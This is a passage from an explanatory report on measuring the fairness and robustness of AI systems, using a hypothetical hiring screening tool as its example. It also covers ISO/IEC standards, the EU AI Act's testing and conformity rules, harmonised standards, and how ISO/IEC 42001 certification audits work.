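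With 10,000 applications and the same selection rates, the interval would narrow to about 0.67–0.74, but with 100 it would be about 0.43–1.15, too wide to be of much use. That is a serious problem for smaller groups such as older women, because a customer may receive only a few dozen applications from them. Small samples can also hide a difference between groups. The tool's measured false negative rate is 30% for both groups, but with only 140 qualified applicants in group B, the true rates could differ by about nine percentage points.

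A significance test assesses only whether a difference is more than chance. ISO/IEC TS 4213 (2022), a technical specification for measuring classification performance, includes the chi-squared test and Fisher's exact test among its methods for doing this. A chi-squared test on the two selection rates gives a probability below one in 100,000 that chance alone would produce a gap this large. This is strong evidence of a difference, but it does not establish whether the true ratio is above or below 0.80.

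*Standards for trustworthy AI in the European Union* (Bisconti and Galisai, 2026) suggests that standards could require confidence intervals for safety-related metrics, as well as reports of how much results vary across runs and hardware. This would help, as long as the standard also specified how an interval affects the pass or fail decision.

### Definitions of robustness

In a draft quality model for AI systems, ISO/IEC (2022) defined robustness as covering "any circumstances". Nobody can test every circumstance, so each practical measure covers only certain changes.

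The simplest measure of robustness is the *performance drop*, the fall in accuracy when conditions change naturally. Accuracy is the probability that f(x) = y, where f is the system, x an input and y the correct answer. A tester measures it on ordinary data and on data from the new conditions, then takes the difference. ISO/IEC 24029-3, a draft standard on statistical tests, gives the example of a speech recogniser for German as spoken in Germany (ISO/IEC, 2025). A tester can measure how much worse it performs with background noise or with Austrian German.

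Accuracy can drop even when the system handles each individual input as well as before. The screening tool is correct for 70% of group A and 79% of group B, or 73.6% of all applicants. If 90% of a new customer's applicants were from group A, overall accuracy would fall to 70.9% only because the mix of applicants was different.

Average accuracy across possible changes overstates robustness against an attacker, who looks for whatever change works. *Worst-case accuracy* is the share of inputs x for which the system f gives the right answer y under every change δ up to a size r, meaning f(x + δ) = y whenever ‖δ‖ ≤ r. The size ‖δ‖ is commonly the square root of the sum of the squared changes to each number in the input. For an image with pixel brightness scaled from 0 to 1, a change of size 1 could turn one pixel from black to white, or alter 1,000 pixels by about 3% of the brightness range each.

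Testing with known attacks tends to overestimate worst-case accuracy. Suppose an image classifier gets 90 of 100 images right, and the best available attack changes the answer on 30 of those 90. Worst-case accuracy is then at most 60%, and a better attack could lower that bound. *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019) notes that researchers have broken many defences that had resisted earlier attacks. A mathematical proof can provide a lower bound. If someone could prove that 40 of the correct answers stay the same under every permitted change to the images, worst-case accuracy would be between 40% and 60%.

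### A certified radius

*Randomised smoothing* is one way to obtain such a proof. It turns a classifier f into a new classifier g. To classify an input, g adds random noise to many copies of it, runs f on each copy and returns the most common answer. The noise follows a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. Let p₁ be the probability that f gives the most common answer under this noise, and p₂ the probability of the runner-up. Cohen and colleagues proved that the answer of g cannot change as long as the input changes by less than

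R = (σ/2) × [Φ⁻¹(p₁) − Φ⁻¹(p₂)]

Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z, and Φ⁻¹ is its inverse. With two classes, p₂ = 1 − p₁, so the formula reduces to R = σΦ⁻¹(p₁). If σ = 0.5 and p₁ = 0.9, then Φ⁻¹(0.9) ≈ 1.28 and the *certified radius* is about 0.64.

The proof uses the worst classifier consistent with p₁. A change of size ‖δ‖ can lower the probability of the top answer no further than Φ(Φ⁻¹(p₁) − ‖δ‖/σ), which stays above one half as long as ‖δ‖ is less than σΦ⁻¹(p₁). The argument does not depend on how f works, so it applies to neural networks of any size. A tester who knows only p₁ and p₂ about f cannot prove a larger radius.

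Sampling error affects this measure too, because the tester has to estimate p₁. If f gives the same answer on 900 of 1,000 noisy copies, a cautious tester would use the lower end of a confidence interval, about 0.88, which would reduce the certified radius to about 0.60.

Adding more noise allows a larger certified radius but makes the images harder to recognise. On ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs in 1,000 categories, Cohen and colleagues' classifier with noise of σ = 0.25 got 67% of unaltered images right, and they could certify a correct answer within a radius of 0.5 for 49%. With σ = 1.00, accuracy on unaltered images fell to 44%, and they could certify a correct answer within a radius of 3 for 12%.

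A certificate guarantees only that an answer is stable, not that it is correct, which is why the ImageNet figures count only correct answers. In ISO/IEC 24029-2, a standard on mathematical proofs of robustness, ISO/IEC (2023) noted that a guarantee for one test input does not extend to other inputs. The radius is also only as meaningful as the distance measure it uses. For images, distance measures changes in brightness. For the screening tool, it would have to combine years of experience with exam marks, so the maker would first need to decide how many marks equal a year of experience.

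### What testers measure in language models

Certified radii are hard to apply to language models, partly because text has no obvious equivalent of a small change in brightness. Adding one word can turn "has managed a team" into "has never managed a team", and a good screening tool should respond to that change. A developer could add noise to the numbers that represent words inside the model, but a radius around those numbers does not correspond to any set of sentences a recruiter would recognise.

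The range of inputs and outputs is a further obstacle. ISO/IEC 24029-2 describes the set of valid English sentences as infinite, and an attacker can add whole paragraphs as well as alter words. Smoothing counts votes among a fixed list of answers, but a language model that writes free text can express the same answer in countless ways. Votes can be counted if the model answers only "select" or "reject". A developer might then prove that the answer stays the same under every substitution from a fixed list of synonyms, but the proof would not cover changes missing from the list.

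Testers mostly estimate how often specified changes to the input cause a failure. The draft of ISO/IEC 24029-3 describes tests that swap neighbouring letters to imitate typing errors, or add random web addresses to social media posts, and then count how often the output changes. A system passes if its failure rate is below a threshold.

Suppose the screening tool uses a language model, and the maker adds typing errors to 500 applications. The decision changes for 25 of them, a failure rate of 5% with a 95% interval of about 3% to 7%. But Bisconti and Galisai point out that the same model can produce different outputs from the same input. If the maker submits the 500 original applications again and 15 decisions change, then typing errors may account for only about two of the five percentage points.

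Bisconti and Galisai consider single scores fragile for generative models, because harmful behaviour can depend on complicated interactions with prompts and with the software tools the model uses. They recommend groups of tests under varied conditions, along with *red teaming*, in which people deliberately try to make a system fail. They would count a test as reproducible if the measured property stays stable under controlled variation, even if the outputs differ. That is a sensible standard for repeatability, but tests with stable results can still miss important attacks.

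### Whether a test measures what it should

*Validity* is the extent to which a test measures what it claims to measure. The fairness figures above depend on the maker knowing who is qualified. But the maker may have only recruiters' judgements, and it cannot observe how rejected applicants would have performed in the job.

Suppose the recruiters overlooked 60 qualified people in group B, all of whom the tool also rejected. The group would then have 200 qualified applicants instead of 140, and the tool would have missed 102 of them. Its actual false negative rate for group B would be 51%, although the maker's report would still give 30% for both groups. The base rates would also be equal, at 50%, so the apparent conflict between definitions would be a result of bad labels. The impact ratio would still be 0.70 because it is calculated without labels. This is an advantage, but it also means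 that the ratio cannot distinguish a biased tool from a difference in qualifications.

The final draft of TS 12791, a technical specification on unwanted bias, addresses part of this problem (ISO/IEC, 2024). Where appropriate, organisations must evaluate the unintended effects that could result from using labels as proxies for something unobservable. The draft warns against assuming that human labels are of high quality and suggests comparing several people's labels for the same data. However, recruiters who share the same prejudice could still agree on biased labels.

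Tests of language models raise similar doubts. According to Bisconti and Galisai, benchmarks often reward matching surface patterns more than generalising, and small changes in the data can cause large drops in performance. They also argue that bias depends on context, so testers need realistic scenarios as well as a score. For generative systems, the TS 12791 draft lists benchmarks such as BBQ, a set of questions that test for social stereotypes, and *counterfactual prompts*, which change only a person's demographic group.

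A model could do well on BBQ and still rank job applicants unfairly, because answering questions about stereotypes is a different task. Changing the name on real applications would be a more valid test of a screening tool, though it would miss bias based on other details, such as a gap in employment. The draft recommends evaluating bias in the context of the intended use, which favours more specific tests like the name change.

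### Standards with methods but no thresholds

Article 15 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk systems to achieve appropriate levels of accuracy and robustness, but the main international standards documents do not specify numerical values for those levels.

The ISO/IEC 24029 series covers the robustness of neural networks. Part 1 (ISO/IEC, 2021) is a report on existing methods. Part 2 requires users to define the input range, the output range and the stability they expect, and helps them prove that a network has that stability. Under the December 2025 draft of part 3, a threshold "shall be determined ahead of the assessment", in light of the system's task and context. Voting on the draft has closed, but part 3 is still under development, according to ISO/IEC.

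The draft of part 3 also leaves a gap that lets an organisation choose a threshold its system already meets. An organisation that sets no threshold at the start of a project must consider "a baseline performance evaluation" when it sets one during development. It could therefore find that typing errors change 5% of decisions and then choose a threshold of 6%.

TS 12791 requires considerably more than ISO/IEC 42001 on this point. In the final draft, an organisation must define its tolerances before it evaluates the system, justify them, make them testable and express any criteria for outputs as numbers. If the system is correct less often for some groups, the organisation must tell the relevant stakeholders and explain the difference. The organisation still chooses the tolerance values. It also selects and justifies its metrics, for which the draft refers it to TR 24027, an earlier report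 on bias.

Even with a limit of five percentage points set in advance, the screening tool would pass on precision and false negative rates but fail on false positive rates, which differ by about 14 points.

The remaining documents concern measurement and vocabulary. TS 4213 covers metrics, data and reporting for classification, and states that the best metric depends on the use. In July, ISO/IEC (2026) issued a draft replacement that also covers other tasks, such as recommendation. According to ISO/IEC (2023), ISO/IEC 25059 supplies consistent terms for specifying and measuring quality. Its 2022 draft treats robustness as a feature of the product and puts fairness under "societal and ethical risk mitigation", which concerns the system in use. The measures for these terms are in a companion document, ISO/IEC 25058, which ISO/IEC is revising.

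| Document | What it supplies | Does it set a threshold? |
|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC TR 24029-1 | Background on robustness methods | No |
| ISO/IEC 24029-2 | Methods for proving robustness | No; the user defines the property to prove |
| ISO/IEC 24029-3 (draft) | Statistical tests of robustness | No; the user must set one |
| ISO/IEC TS 12791 (final draft) | Steps for finding and treating bias | No; the organisation must set and justify tolerances in advance |
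| ISO/IEC TR 24027 | Types of bias and metrics for assessing it | No; it is a technical report and contains no requirements |
| ISO/IEC TS 4213 | Metrics, significance tests and reporting for classification | No |
| ISO/IEC 25059 | A quality model and vocabulary | No |

These documents deal with particular systems, but a buyer cannot tell how robust a system is from a statement that it "follows ISO/IEC 24029-2" unless the statement also specifies the property checked, the range of inputs and the result.

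No single threshold suits every sector, so Bisconti and Galisai propose general standards for methods, supplemented by *sectoral profiles* that specify the metrics and thresholds for each use. A clinical profile, for example, could set the minimum share of ill patients that a system must detect. This addresses the technical problem well, but whoever writes the profile for hiring tools will still have to choose between precision, error rates and selection rates.

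### Choosing the metric

Choosing between definitions of fairness is a value judgement. Chouldechova called fairness "a social and ethical concept, not a statistical one", and Kleinberg and colleagues declined to recommend how to resolve the conflicts they found. Mathematics can show that a developer must give something up, but not whether an equal chance for qualified applicants matters more than equal selection rates. If the choice depends on values, there is a strong case for a procedure that lets affected people take part in it.

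Davis and Schmidt (2025) raise this concern about European standards in *Standardised bias?*. They argue that the AI Act has left difficult normative questions about bias to bodies whose expertise is mainly technical. TS 12791 and a related European document avoid the disagreement over what bias is. Standards bodies arguably lack the legitimacy to settle the matter themselves, and they may never reach agreement among people with opposing interests. The resulting standards could be too vague to guide anyone or too rigid for the variety of systems they must cover.

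Nobody can check the result of a procedure that never produces a metric. Suppose two makers of AI tools both consult applicants. The first then commits to "monitor fairness across groups". The second commits to keep false negative rates within five percentage points of each other, on a sample with at least 500 qualified applicants from each group. An auditor can confirm that both consultations took place, but only the second commitment sets a limit that a tool could fail to meet.

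The two positions are compatible because one concerns who should choose the metric and the other concerns what the choice must specify. A procedure can settle the metric, the threshold, the minimum sample and the treatment of uncertainty, as long as it does so before anyone sees the results. The reply refutes the stronger claim that a good procedure makes a stated metric unnecessary, but it does not support choosing a metric because it is easy to compute. The impact ratio is easy to check and needs no labels, but applicants might reasonably care more about how often the tool rejects qualified people.

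TS 12791 comes close to combining the two. Under the final draft, an organisation must declare which stakeholders took part in the decision, and those stakeholders must indicate whether they are satisfied with how the system operates, though the clause attaches no consequence to their answer.

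## How the EU AI Act combines procedures and test results

The EU AI Act makes it a legal duty to set metrics and thresholds before testing a high-risk system. It is a product law, like the EU's laws on toys and lifts. A *provider*, the company that develops a system and sells it under its own name, must show that the system meets the law's requirements before it goes on sale. Since 1985, EU laws of this kind have contained only "essential requirements" and left the technical details to harmonised standards, as the European Commission explained in a reply to the European Ombudsman.

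High-risk systems fall into two groups. Annex III of the Act lists sensitive uses, including recruitment, so the screening tool falls in this group. AI can also be high-risk when it is a safety component of a product covered by the EU laws listed in Annex I, such as those on medical devices. The requirements are largely the same for both groups.

### What the provider must do and what the system must achieve

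Article 9 requires the provider to run a risk management system throughout the AI system's life. The provider identifies known and reasonably foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, takes measures against them, and judges whether the remaining risk is acceptable. The provider must also test the system before sale against "prior defined metrics and probabilistic thresholds", according to the text that DATUREX, a German data protection consultancy, reproduces online.

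The Act does not define a probabilistic threshold. One natural reading is a limit that the system must meet with a stated level of confidence. Suppose the maker of the screening tool decides in advance that it must be 95% confident that the tool rejects no more than 35% of qualified applicants in each group. In its test, the tool rejects 90 of 300 qualified applicants in group A and 42 of 140 in group B, or 30% of each. With n qualified applicants, the upper limit of a one-sided 95% interval is roughly

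0.30 + 1.645 × √(0.30 × 0.70/n)

This is 34.4% for group A and 36.4% for group B. The tool passes for group A but fails for group B only because the sample from group B is smaller. If the measured rate stayed at 30%, the tool would need a sample of at least 228 qualified applicants from group B to pass.

The maker must set the threshold before the test, so it cannot raise the figure to 37% after seeing this result and call the same test a pass. However, it may have learned from earlier trials which threshold the tool could meet, and Article 9 does not expressly prohibit this.

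The threshold must also be appropriate to the system's intended purpose. A *market surveillance authority*, the national regulator that checks products on sale, could therefore object to a threshold even if the maker had properly documented and met it. This is an important difference from ISO/IEC 42001, which largely leaves the criteria to the organisation. Its practical effect will depend on whether authorities are willing to challenge companies' thresholds.

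Article 10 requires training, validation and testing data to be relevant, sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, complete and free of errors. The provider must examine the data for biases that could harm people's rights or lead to unlawful discrimination, and take measures to detect, prevent and reduce them. A provider that trained its screening tool on past hiring decisions, for example, would have to consider whether recruiters had overlooked qualified people in group B. Article 10 is the closest the Act comes to a fairness requirement for the tool, but it sets no limit on the difference between groups' selection rates or error rates. Anti-discrimination laws apply separately.

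To look for bias, the provider needs to know which group each person belongs to. If A and B are ethnic groups, this is sensitive personal data, which EU law normally restricts. Article 4a, which *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) added to the Act, lets providers process such data to detect and correct bias, but only when this is strictly necessary and other data, such as synthetic data, would not be enough. The provider must not share the data with other parties and must delete them once it has corrected the bias or the retention period ends, whichever comes first. These rules are sensible protections for applicants but, read literally, would also make it hard for an outside auditor to repeat the provider's calculation.

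Article 15 requires a system to have appropriate levels of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and to perform consistently throughout its life. It must cope with errors and faults, and resist attacks such as tampering with its training data. The provider must state the accuracy levels and metrics in the instructions for use, so an employer that bought the screening tool might read that it is correct for 73.6% of applicants. Article 13, on transparency, adds that the instructions must report performance for specific groups "when appropriate". The customer therefore receives measurements, but the Act sets no minimum for them.

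Article 17 requires providers to have a quality management system with written policies and procedures on 13 matters, including design control, data management, the risk management system under Article 9, monitoring after sale, incident reporting, and the responsibilities of managers and staff. Providers must specify which tests they will carry out before, during and after development, and how often. If they do not apply harmonised standards in full, they must also explain how else they will ensure that the system meets the requirements. The article is mostly about procedures, but their purpose is to make each system comply with the rest of the Act.

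The effort Article 17 requires should be proportionate to the provider's size. In 2026 the European Union let small and medium-sized companies without partner or linked enterprises meet some elements of the article in a simplified way, which only microenterprises could do before. These companies must still provide the same level of protection.

### Self-assessment and notified bodies

The Act has two main procedures for assessing conformity. Under *internal control* (Annex VI), the provider carries out the assessment itself. Under Annex VII, a *notified body* reviews the provider's quality management system and the technical documentation, which describes the AI system's design, data, tests and performance. A notified body is an independent organisation that an EU state has designated to assess products under EU law.

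| | Internal control (Annex VI) | Notified body (Annex VII) |
|---|---|---|
| Quality management system | The provider verifies that it complies with Article 17 | The notified body assesses it and audits it periodically |
| Technical documentation | The provider checks that it demonstrates compliance and matches the actual development process and monitoring | The notified body examines it, with access to data sets where necessary |
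| Tests | The provider relies on its own | The notified body can ask for more, and carries out its own if the provider's are unsatisfactory |
| Access to the trained model | The provider already has it | The notified body gets access only if other reasonable means of checking have proved insufficient |
| Result | The provider declares conformity | The notified body issues a certificate, and the provider declares conformity |

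The screening tool would go through internal control. The European Union noted in 2026 that, among the uses in Annex III, only biometric systems, such as those that identify people by their faces, currently involve notified bodies. The maker could therefore sell its tool before any outsider had seen the selection rates. A market surveillance authority could demand the documentation later, but by then the tool might already have rejected thousands of applicants.

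The notified body's assessors can approve a system based on the provider's own test results if they find them convincing, so even their review does not guarantee an independent test. Annex VII still gives them much more power than auditors who may only read policies, because they can examine the data and run tests themselves.

A provider of a biometric system may choose the internal control procedure only if it has applied harmonised standards, or *common specifications* the Commission has adopted in their place, for the requirements in Articles 8 to 15. EN 18286, the only harmonised standard so far, concerns Article 17. Until there are standards or specifications for Articles 8 to 15, a provider of face recognition software would need a notified body.

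AI in products covered by Annex I goes through the assessment procedure in the relevant product law, with the Act's requirements added. Some of these laws let manufacturers assess their own products if they follow harmonised standards. The European Union confirmed in 2026 that manufacturers keep this option when a product includes high-risk AI, but they must then apply standards or common specifications covering all the Act's requirements for the AI system, as well as those for the product.

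### What the Act needs from standards

The Act leaves much of the meaning of words such as "appropriate" to standards. *Harmonised Standards for the European AI Act*, a 2024 brief from the Joint Research Centre, the Commission's research service, set out what those standards should contain. It found that existing international standards tended to focus on organisations and their objectives, whereas the Act addresses risks to individuals. For example, an unfair rejection by the screening tool is a risk to the tool's maker if it leads to a lawsuit or a lost customer. If the applicant never finds out, the maker may lose nothing, but the applicant has still lost a chance at a job.

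The JRC therefore called for standards that focus on systems and products and cover every stage from the first idea to monitoring and updates after sale. The standards should contain requirements that an assessor can verify, because a document that offers only guidance cannot support a presumption of conformity. Providers should also show through tests, with suitable metrics and thresholds, that their risk management measures work, not just record that they adopted them.

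The brief was more cautious about accuracy. It acknowledged that standards might be unable to prescribe metrics and thresholds for every high-risk system, or to explain fully how to measure them. Their main task should be to ensure that providers choose metrics and thresholds that are "demonstrably appropriate and effective". Similarly, for robustness, standards should specify the conditions for testing and the criteria for choosing measures. Some standards could be more specific about particular technologies, such as computer vision.

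This requirement is still mixed, but it is more demanding because the provider has to justify its choices as well as document them. The provider might defend a 35% limit on wrongly rejected applicants by showing that experienced recruiters reject 40%. An assessor could check that comparison, but would also need to know whether doing better than recruiters is good enough, and the brief does not answer such questions.

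According to the European Commission, the goals and definitions of ISO/IEC 42001 are not aligned with the quality management system that the Act requires, so it requested a new standard. The JRC thought that some clauses of ISO/IEC 42001 could still be useful as references, so a company certified to it may be able to reuse some of its records and procedures.

### Missed deadlines and the first harmonised standard

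The European Commission requested standards in May 2023, before the Act became law. It lists ten areas: risk management, data, logging, transparency, human oversight, accuracy, robustness, cybersecurity, quality management and conformity assessment. CEN and CENELEC missed the first deadline, April 2025. The Commission updated the request that June and extended the deadline to August 2025, but the two bodies missed that too, according to *AI Act* (2025), a European Parliament Research timeline with updates to October 2026.

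The JRC reported in 2024 that committees often struggled to agree on which new standards to write and what they should cover. In October 2025, CEN and CENELEC announced measures to speed up the work (Prickett, *First standard for EU AI Act targets quality management regime*).

The requirements for Annex III systems were due to apply from 2 August 2026. Less than a month before that date, the European Union postponed them to 2 December 2027 and the requirements for AI in Annex I products to 2 August 2028. It argued that delays in preparing standards and guidance and in setting up national authorities could raise compliance costs too much to justify the original date.

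Providers could legally have complied without harmonised standards, but each would have had to work out what level of accuracy was appropriate and be ready to defend its answer, which is a real burden for a small company. But the postponement also makes job applicants wait another 16 months for the protections in Articles 9 to 15.

Some applicants may have to wait much longer. The high-risk rules apply to a system put on the market before the new date only if its design later changes significantly. The maker could launch its screening tool in November 2027 and keep selling the same version to new employers without meeting those rules. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design stays the same. An updated model might well count as a significant change, so the exemption matters most for rarely updated tools.

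CEN and CENELEC adopted EN 18286 on 12 July 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert. The Commission announced on 19 October that it had cited the standard in the Official Journal, according to *La Unión Europea publica la primera norma armonizada*, an article on the Spanish engineering website Ingenieros.es. The standard sets requirements for establishing, implementing and maintaining a quality management system, and CEN and CENELEC say it applies to AI providers in any sector.

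EN 18286 covers only the EU AI Act's requirements on quality management. A maker that follows the standard can presume that it has an adequate system for planning and recording its tests, but not that its tool is accurate or its data representative. BSI, the British standards body, says EN 18286 can help organisations manage risk, trace decisions and build in human oversight, but its claim that the standard provides "presumption of conformity with the EU AI Act" is too broad.

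Where the presumption applies, public authorities must prove that the provider does not comply, as the European Commission explains. But in October 2026 the other requested standards were still under development, according to European Parliament Research. Providers therefore had an officially recognised way to organise their testing before they had one for deciding how accurate or robust a system should be.

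### Can standards settle questions about rights?

Waiting for the remaining standards makes sense only if they can settle the questions the Act leaves open. Mélanie Gornet and Winston Maxwell (2024), in *The European approach to regulating AI through technical standards*, doubt that technical standards can do this for questions of fundamental rights. Engineers can often agree on how much weight a lift cable must hold. It is harder to agree on whether a 15-point difference in selection rates is lawful, because that may depend on the job, the employer's reasons and the available alternatives. A standard can specify how to measure the difference, but a court may have to decide whether the employer can justify it.

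One reply is that a standard need not be final, since an authority can rebut the presumption of conformity. Providers also need guidance before a dispute reaches court. Without a standard, each provider would make the first judgement on its own, and courts would never review most of those judgements. This is a good reason to have standards for measurement and justification, but a weaker reason to let a standards committee decide how much inequality is acceptable.

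In *Three pathways for standardisation and ethical disclosure by default* (2024), Johann Laux, Sandra Wachter and Brent Mittelstadt propose a different role for standards, which would require minimum tests, documentation and public reporting but leave the difficult ethical choices to people closer to where the system is used. For the screening tool, the maker would publish selection rates, precision and error rates for each group. An employer and its staff representatives could then decide whether to buy the tool or demand a different balance between the measures.

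Mandatory disclosure would make it much harder for the maker to report only the metric on which its tool looks best. It would also spare a committee from having to choose one definition of fairness for all of Europe. The main weakness is that the people with the most to lose may have no say. Job applicants can't choose which tool an employer uses, and an employer in a hurry may care more about speed than false negative rates. Disclosure helps applicants only if somebody with power over the purchase acts on it, or if regulators and claimants can use the published figures.

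Bisconti and Galisai propose general procedures with sector-specific thresholds, which would add a limit that a tool could fail to meet. A good limit would protect applicants more than disclosure alone does, but someone still has to choose it.

These proposals can be combined. Standards bodies could define how to measure error rates and require providers to publish them, while a public authority could set any minimum that protects fundamental rights. The Act already offers one possible route, since the Commission can adopt common specifications if suitable standards are not available. A politically accountable body would then be responsible for the minimum, although choosing it would still be as difficult.

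### Who writes the standards

The standards come from JTC 21, a joint committee that CEN and CENELEC set up in 2021. Experts join through their national standards bodies. According to Adam Leon Smith in *prEN 18286, Artificial Intelligence*, another 17 organisations can comment on drafts as partners or liaisons, including the European Trade Union Confederation and Equinet, a network of equality bodies. CEN-CENELEC's *First Standard Approved under the AI Act* reports that experts from ANEC, which represents consumers in standardisation, contributed to EN 18286 from the start. Groups outside industry can therefore take part, but the right to comment is weaker than a vote, and using it requires staff with time and expertise.

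Corporate Europe Observatory, a campaign group that monitors lobbying, complained to the Ombudsman in 2025 that a few large companies dominated the process. It wanted the Commission to publish the experts' affiliations, make consultants name their clients, and release minutes and working documents. It also wanted a better balance of interests in the committees. The group had asked for the affiliations earlier, but the responsible Commission department replied that it held no documents containing them. Without the affiliations, the claim of dominance is difficult to confirm or refute, which is a reason to publish them.

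In its reply to the Ombudsman, the European Commission described standardisation as a private, market-driven activity based on consensus. Seven of its officials were registered as observers and counsellors in JTC 21. They attended meetings and advised on the law, but did not vote or draft the standards. The Commission also required reports every six months that covered, among other things, how CEN and CENELEC had included small companies and groups representing society.

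The Commission accepted responsibility for checking the finished standards. In *James Elliott Construction* (2016), the EU's Court of Justice treated harmonised standards as part of EU law and referred to the Commission's "detailed monitoring" of the work. The Commission said that it would use its own experts to assess each finished AI standard against the Act before citing it. By February 2025, about a dozen officials had reviewed all the existing drafts. After citation, the European Parliament or a member state can object formally, and the Commission can then restrict or withdraw the reference.

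These checks can catch a standard that contradicts the Act. They are less useful where the Act requires only something "appropriate", because several different thresholds might be compatible with that word. In those cases, it matters more who helped draft the standard. On 27 November 2026, the Ombudswoman, Teresa Anjinho, asked the Commission to make the development of the standards more transparent (European Ombudsman, *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026).

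### The code of practice for general-purpose AI

The Act has separate rules for *general-purpose AI models*, such as the large language models behind chatbots. By October 2026 the Commission had not requested harmonised standards for them, according to European Parliament Research. Instead, it points developers to a voluntary Code of Practice, which it has endorsed as a way to comply. Following the code does not create a presumption of conformity.

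Commitment 8 of the code concerns responsibility for *systemic risk*, the risk of large-scale harm from the most capable models. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026), a legal analysis with a checklist for developers, explains the commitment's three measures. A developer must first allocate four responsibilities: risk oversight, risk ownership, support and monitoring, and assurance. A board committee might oversee the risks, senior managers own them, a chief risk officer support and monitor those managers, and internal auditors provide assurance. The developer describes this allocation in its safety framework.

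The developer must also give these people enough staff, money, information and computing power, and promote a healthy risk culture. An outsider could check the first two measures fairly easily from an organisation chart and a budget, but culture is harder to verify. None of the three requires measuring the model itself, but other commitments in the code require developers to evaluate their models and decide whether the remaining risk is acceptable.

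## How organisations are certified and systems are tested

An organisation that wants an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate hires a certification body to audit its AI management system. ISO/IEC 17021-1 sets the rules for certifying management systems of every kind, from quality to information security. ISO/IEC 42006, *Requirements for bodies providing audit and certification of artificial intelligence management systems* (2025), adds rules for certifying AI management systems.

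### From scope to renewal

The organisation first proposes a scope for the certificate, such as the maker's recruitment-software department. According to AIQI, even a new business that is not yet fully operational may be able to get a certificate if it can show that its procedures and governance are in place. An organisation can therefore be certified with very little experience of using its procedures.

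Before the audit, the certifier must ask which records, such as source code or raw data, the organisation considers too confidential to share. It then decides whether it can audit the management system adequately without them. If it cannot, the audit cannot go ahead until the two sides agree on access.

Stage 1 is mainly a document review. According to LRQA's *ISO 42001 Client Information Note*, a certifier's guide for its customers, the auditor usually reviews the scope, the AI policy, the main roles, the risks and the statement of applicability. The auditor then plans stage 2 and reports any problems, graded by severity, so that the organisation can deal with them beforehand. An auditor should notice at this stage if the maker had excluded the control on suppliers but licensed a language model from another company.

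In stage 2, auditors check whether the organisation follows its documents. They interview staff, observe work and read a sample of records. Suppose the maker changed its tool 50 times last year and skipped a required test for five of those changes. An auditor who reads five change records at random has a 58% chance of seeing none of those five. Reading 15 records would reduce that chance to 15%.

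Under ISO/IEC 17021-1, a nonconformity is *major* if it affects the management system's ability to achieve its intended results, and *minor* otherwise. The certifier must verify that the organisation has corrected any major nonconformity before granting a certificate, but a credible plan to correct a minor one is enough.

Suppose again that the maker's own criteria permit an impact ratio as low as 0.65 and no outside rule requires more. Its stage 2 audit might go like this:

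| What the auditor checks | Evidence in the sample | Finding |
|---|---|---|
| Risk criteria | A signed document that permits a ratio as low as 0.65 | Conforms |
| Testing | A test report with a ratio of 0.70 | Conforms |
| Response to a recruiter's complaint | A file recording that the maker investigated and found the ratio within its criteria | Conforms |
| Staff competence | Training records for five of six engineers | Minor nonconformity |

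The maker submits a plan to train the sixth engineer and receives its certificate. It does not have to change the tool, whose impact ratio is still 0.70.

A good auditor could also ask how the maker justified 0.65 and whether it considered what applicants expect. But ISO/IEC 42006 prohibits certifiers from recommending specific solutions for a client's AI system, so the auditor could not advise the maker to retrain its model.

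Someone who did not take part in the audit makes the final certification decision. The certificate is valid for three years, with a surveillance audit each year and a recertification audit at the end. The Cloud Security Alliance's *What to Expect in the ISO 42001 Certification Process* estimates that a surveillance audit takes two to five days or more, about a third as long as the initial audit. That implies an initial audit of roughly 6 to 15 days. Surveillance audits often look at only a sample of the controls. The maker could pass each surveillance audit with the same ratio, as long as it kept testing, reviewing and recording.

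### Who checks the certifier

The organisation pays the certifier that audits it, which ISO/IEC 17021-1 acknowledges as a potential threat to impartiality. A strict certifier could lose customers to a lenient one. ISO/IEC rules are meant to limit this threat, but they don't remove the commercial incentive to keep a client. They prohibit certifiers from advising their ISO/IEC 42001 clients on AI management, information security, data protection or risk management. Certifiers also may not carry out a client's internal audits, even under another name, or outsource the certification work. They must have insurance or similar cover in proportion to their clients' turnover.

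Auditors need a university-level education or equivalent training, four years of practical experience in information technology or data protection, and at least one year of work related to AI. They also need at least 24 hours of relevant training and recent experience of auditing management systems. A team leader normally needs experience of three ISO/IEC 42001 audits, but until the end of 2027 three information security audits can count instead.

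One year is little preparation for judging whether a company has chosen a sensible fairness metric. The audit team as a whole must know more, including how to assess impacts, data quality and bias, and AIQI notes that technical experts can support auditors. However, the rules do not require the team to run the model, whereas New York City's rules on hiring tools require an auditor to calculate impact ratios.

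Accreditation adds a check on the certifier. A national accreditation body reviews the certifier's files, watches its auditors at work and assesses whether they meet both standards. It can catch a certifier that skips stage 2 or sends unqualified staff. Accreditation is voluntary, so a buyer should check whether a certifier has it. In June 2026 DQS, a German certifier, said accreditation arrangements for ISO/IEC 42001 were still developing.

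### What a certificate covers

An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate is evidence that a management system within a stated scope met the standard's requirements at the time of the audit, but not that a model is accurate, fair or safe. ISO/IEC 42006 requires each certificate to state that it does not authorise labelling products, processes or services. The maker could advertise its certified management system, but could not put a certification mark on the screening tool.

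The certificate must also identify the version of the statement of applicability it is based on. The statement lists the controls the company excluded, so a buyer who can obtain it learns much more than one who sees only a logo on a website.

Several large AI companies hold or have held certificates. Amazon's cloud division announced one in November 2024 for four services, including Bedrock, which gives customers access to language models from several companies. AI Governance Handbook's *International Standards (ISO/IEC)*, an online reference, reports that Anthropic received one in January 2025, followed by IBM for its Granite language models. The handbook calls Anthropic's certificate the first, although Amazon had announced its own earlier. Microsoft announced one in 2025 for its 365 Copilot assistant.

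These differences in scope matter to buyers because a cloud service's certificate covers how the provider manages that service, while the developer of a model available there may have no certificate at all. Anthropic's certificate predates ISO/IEC 42006 by about six months, so its auditors did not initially have to meet the final version of the AI-specific rules.

### How to test a system

A system test examines how one system behaves. In *Assessing High-Risk AI Systems under the EU AI Act*, Buscemi, Deckenbrunnen and colleagues (2025) distinguish *controls*, such as governance and documentation, from *tests*, which measure behaviour under specified conditions. They classify each way of verifying the Act's requirements as a control or a test, and by whether it targets data, a model, a process or the final product.

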